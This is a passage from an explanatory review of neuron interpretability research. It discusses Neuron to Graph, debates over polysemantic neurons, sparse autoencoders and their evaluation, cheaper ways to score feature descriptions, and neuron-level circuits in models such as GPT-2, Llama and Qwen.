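The main comparison tests the full system against the same system without revision. Revising descriptions with feedback raises their scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. Both versions split the neuron into several meanings, so the comparison doesn't measure how much splitting helps. Some of the gain may come from tuning descriptions to the reported score, which the system uses to guide its revisions.

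The counts of meanings are similarly uncertain, so the table doesn't establish that an average Llama neuron has five unrelated meanings. Liu and colleagues tell the first model to keep every plausible pattern, which could produce too many groups, and the number of groups also depends on how finely the clustering step divides the patterns.

### Are most neurons polysemantic after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had largely misread the evidence for polysemanticity and superposition. OpenAI credits Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, with the original idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. By that 2023 project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about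 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many newer models, activations can be strong in either direction, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. A neuron with one job at each pole could therefore count as clean despite having two jobs. The 90% also depends on the audit's cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the number as a rough guide.

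The larger disagreement is over what "unrelated" means. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that start to detect neighbouring cases as well as what they first detected. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a neuron graph, "diy" and "do it yourself" would look like two separate behaviours, and only the neuron's history shows the connection. This is a good reason to be careful with split graphs. But people easily find links in hindsight, as Bolukbasi's annotators did for 14% of random sets of sentences, so an audit like this needs a strict test of relatedness.

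*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, has more detailed experiments on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It grouped each neuron's firings by which parts of the model cause them and which parts use the result, instead of by what the texts have in common. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though according to the paper some neurons really do have several meanings. Its descriptions were 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. That is an easier test than telling real firings from near misses, where Huang and colleagues found OpenAI's descriptions lacking.

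The companion paper also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of the model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results don't test the 90% estimate, but they mean a full account of a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each neuron had only one meaning.

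In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these lists with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

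One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and N2G would probably give it a split graph, but its output does the same thing in both cases. An automated description of the neuron's inputs, made with the method of Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention John.

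This result is compatible with the earlier view that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it measures the concepts a neuron contributes, not the inputs it fires on. The 1% also refers only to concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times, for instance when its activation changes sign.

This is harder to reconcile with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which Anthropic published three months earlier. Turner and colleagues assume that each neuron activation contributes to multiple features, in ways that depend on context. The difference may partly depend on what counts as a feature, since a reader could see "John" as one concept while the model represents it with several features. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing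 many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This agrees with Huang and colleagues, who could not change an answer through any single neuron.

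## What happened to N2G when research moved to sparse autoencoders?

From late 2023, many researchers turned from single neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. Some still used N2G, but mostly to compare autoencoders. N2G could check features for false alarms at a time when doing this with GPT-4 was too expensive.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations on each token into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Its decoder approximately rebuilds the original activations from the few features that aren't zero.

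In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic calculate each feature like this:

feature i = ReLU(weighted sum of the activations + constant)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature also has a direction, a list of amounts to add to the activations when the feature is active. The decoder adds these up:

rebuilt activations = constant + sum of (feature i × direction i)

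The four-neuron layer from the last section stored six features by making a different pair of neurons fire for each. An autoencoder for that layer could have six features, one per pair. The feature for A and B would add their activations, subtract 1 and set any negative result to zero. If A and B both output 1 while C and D output 0, this feature is 1 and the other five are 0. The decoder can then rebuild the original activations from one feature instead of two neurons.

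Training adjusts these weights to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. With that goal alone, the autoencoder could spread the information over all its features, and they would not have to be meaningful. Bricken and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows with the sum of the feature activations, so training favours solutions with few active features.

### Why researchers adopted them

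The alternative was to build models in which more neurons respond to only one thing, which was the aim of SoLU. Bricken and colleagues tried a more extreme version, in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

They explain this with a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent. Four features are equally likely, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model's average cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, is about 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the loss is about 0.69. The model predicts better with the polysemantic neuron, so training will tend to produce one even without superposition.

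Bricken and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied one autoencoder with 4,096 features in detail. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neurons showed almost no sign of this feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic in its top 20 examples, and only in one of them.

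One author then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

They also used a version of OpenAI's method, with Claude writing the descriptions and predicting the activations. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. When Claude used the descriptions to predict which next tokens a feature made more likely, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

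Cunningham and colleagues, who studied autoencoders independently, also used OpenAI's method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that features are interpretable and potentially more monosemantic than neurons.

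### Why OpenAI turned to N2G

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features at OpenAI. Six of the nine had also worked on the company's 2023 neuron paper, but they argued that its explanation score depended too much on recall.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that predicts the feature will fire on every "stop" gets a high score, even though it is wrong about "bus stop" and "stop here". Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness in neuron descriptions. Gao and colleagues expected it to get worse as autoencoders grew and their features became more specific.

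Measuring precision would expose the error, but it takes a lot of text. If "stop" appears once in every 5,000 tokens, GPT-4 would have to read about 500,000 tokens to find 100 places where the description predicts a firing, and then do the same for every other feature. N2G predicts by matching tokens, so it can search that much text with very little compute. Gao and colleagues called it "substantially less expressive but much cheaper".

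The researchers also changed how N2G's passages were selected. The original N2G built each graph from ten of a neuron's most strongly activating passages. The new version used up to 16 passages chosen at random from all those that activated the feature, and the researchers measured recall on another 16. Weak activations therefore counted in both the graph and the test, which partly fixes the original experiment's reliance on strongly activating passages.

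For each passage, the modified N2G finds the shortest run of tokens, ending where the feature fires, that keeps at least half of the original activation. It then replaces each token in that run with padding, one at a time, and makes the position a wildcard if the feature still fires. It also adds a padding token at the start to test whether the feature depends on its position in the text. The procedure Gao and colleagues describe has no equivalent of the original BERT step, which looked for substitute words.

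### What N2G's scores measured

One use of the modified N2G was to compare ReLU and TopK autoencoders. ReLU autoencoders rely on a penalty to keep most features inactive, but the penalty also pushes the active features towards zero. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, because they keep only the k largest features on each token and set the rest to zero.

When the autoencoders had the same number of features and a similar number active, N2G's recall was more than 1.5 times as high on TopK features as on ReLU features, and its precision was more than 90% as high. For example, if N2G had a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4 on ReLU features, its F1 would be 0.48 on those features and at least 0.57 on TopK features.

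Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. For example, a ReLU feature for "don't stop" might also fire weakly on unrelated words. No simple token pattern would predict those firings, so recall would fall. In a TopK autoencoder, stronger features would usually take all k places, so the weak firings would disappear.

The researchers used average N2G scores to judge autoencoders, rather than reading individual graphs to learn what features meant. This makes sense only if features that N2G describes well are better features, and their other results give some reason to doubt that. N2G generally did best when few features were active at once. But allowing more active features, up to a point, made single features better at detecting known concepts, such as sentiment, and meant that switching off a feature affected fewer of the model's possible next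 tokens. Similarly, N2G did better in early layers, while results on the other two measures were better in later layers. Someone who chose an autoencoder by its N2G score alone might just be picking the one with the simplest features.

Precision and recall also varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. Gao and colleagues show one feature with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its graph was almost always right when it predicted a firing but missed 44% of actual firings. Another feature had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, which makes its graph practically useless.

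### Replacing features with N2G's predictions

A more demanding test is to replace a model's real features with predictions from their descriptions and see how well the model still works. Bricken and colleagues considered this in 2023 and estimated that using a large language model to predict 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

N2G made the test affordable. Gao and colleagues used it to predict the features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The decoder turned the predictions into activations, the rest of GPT-2 ran on those, and the researchers measured how well it predicted the next token. They first multiplied each feature's predictions by a correction factor:

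factor = average of (predicted × real) ÷ average of (predicted²)

Suppose N2G predicts 4 on two tokens, but the real activations are 4 and 0. The factor is 0.5, so both predictions become 2. A graph that often predicts activation where there is none therefore has less influence on the result.

The predictions explained more of GPT-2's performance than bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) did, though bigrams are a weak baseline. The results were better for larger and sparser autoencoders. Gao and colleagues concluded that N2G can capture only "very simple patterns", and hoped for more expressive descriptions whose precision could still be checked with little compute.

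### N2G on reasoning steps

Researchers were still using N2G in 2026. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder whose features describe a whole step of reasoning, such as one line of a solution to a maths problem. The decoder receives the earlier steps when it reconstructs the current one, so the features need to store only what the current step adds.

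Yang and colleagues used N2G to find text patterns for each feature, then had Gemini 3 Pro turn the patterns into labels of three to six words. They also measured how well N2G predicted the features when they trained the autoencoder with different sparsity targets. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Sparsity target | GSM8K (school maths) | NuminaMath (harder maths) | OpenCodeInstruct (code) |
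|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 64.0 | 36.8 |

The target controls the sum of all the feature activations, so a target of 3 is stricter than 10. Yang and colleagues think the strictest target forces several concepts into one feature, and N2G then has to put unrelated patterns in the same graph. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the score on NuminaMath rises when the target drops from 5 to 3.

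Gao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since N2G did better on their autoencoders when fewer features were active. But limiting total activation differs from limiting the number of active features, and the autoencoders were also very different. One of Gao and colleagues' autoencoders had 32,768 features, with 32 (about 0.1%) active on each token. In Yang and colleagues' model, about 29% of the features were active on an average GSM8K step. Their model also had no more features than its encoder's output had dimensions, which left much less room for specialised features.

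The high scores at target 10 may also come partly from features that are active most of the time. If a feature fires on 80% of steps, always predicting a firing gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. On average, 67% of the features active on either of two GSM8K steps were active on both, which suggests that many features fire very often. Gao and colleagues saw this effect in an autoencoder with 512 of its 2,048 features active at once, whose features were easy to describe with N2G. Yang and colleagues don't compare N2G with always predicting a firing, or explain how they adapted a method that works on tokens to features that describe whole steps.

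Yang and colleagues' F1 scores also aren't directly comparable with those in the original N2G paper. They calculated F1 from average precision and average recall, while Foote and colleagues calculated it for each neuron and then averaged the results, which always gives an equal or lower number. Yang and colleagues' method would have raised N2G's original layer 0 score from 0.68 to 0.75.

### Cheaper ways to check English descriptions

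N2G appealed to Gao and colleagues mainly because it was cheap, but that advantage soon mattered less. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features in English would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Much of the saving came from giving the language model easier tasks. OpenAI's method has the model predict the activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues, most of whom worked at EleutherAI, instead tested two tasks named detection and fuzzing. In detection, the model reads a description of a feature and decides which passages activate it. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

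Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing. The cheapest form of OpenAI's method cost $3,600. At these prices, describing every neuron in N2G's original six-layer model and scoring the descriptions with detection would cost about $110. The cheaper scores weren't obviously worse. Fuzzing had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for OpenAI's method and 0.59 for detection.

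Detection also includes passages in which the feature is inactive, so it measures precision as well as recall. Gao and colleagues had used N2G for the same reason. But random inactive passages are a weak test of precision. If one passage in 500 contains "stop", a test with 100 inactive passages has only about an 18% chance of including the word. EleutherAI acknowledged this problem. When it had a language model write ten texts to fit each description, it found that for a significant fraction of the descriptions, the model wrote texts that didn't activate the feature. N2G can still search far more text for false alarms, but only when the description consists of token patterns.

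The English scores also support the idea that N2G struggles with later layers because it can only list tokens. Paulo and colleagues found that these scores were lower in the first few layers and then stayed about the same, whereas Gao and colleagues found that early layers were the easiest for N2G. However, the two studies used different models and autoencoders.

### Doubts about autoencoders

One reason for doubt is that features can get high interpretability scores even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar fuzzing scores for autoencoders trained on ordinary language models and on the same models with randomised weights, in many of the settings it tested. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared.

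The likely reason is that a random model still carries information about which token it has just read. Its features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The gap in scores was larger for small models. This is consistent with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, who randomised the weights of a one-layer model and found many single-token features and others they couldn't interpret.

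Nobody seems to have run N2G on a random model. It might give a random model's later layers higher scores than a trained model's, because features that respond to one token are the easiest for a neuron graph to describe.

It is also unclear whether researchers needed autoencoders in the first place. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. One task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". To test a circuit, they set every other part of the model to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb.

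In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons passed this test almost perfectly, and they were as small as circuits made from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole MLP layer, which mixes its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's importance removed the remaining difference in size.

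Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the ones related to Texas made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the strength of just one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions, which is an exception to Huang and colleagues' results on single neurons.

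These results undermine the argument that circuits made of neurons must be much larger than circuits made of features. Neurons also have the advantage of being parts of the model itself, while an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. When Gao and colleagues put their 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

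But a small circuit can still be hard to understand, because a neuron that is essential for verb agreement can also respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily, and that automatic descriptions need to improve. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. The late-2026 studies of single neurons reach more optimistic conclusions, but they use richer evidence than the tokens on which a neuron fires.

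The case for studying neurons is therefore stronger than it looked in 2024, but this hardly strengthens the case for N2G. A neuron that tracks plural subjects would have to respond to "parents", "managers", "secretaries" and thousands of other nouns, and its graph would have to list them all.
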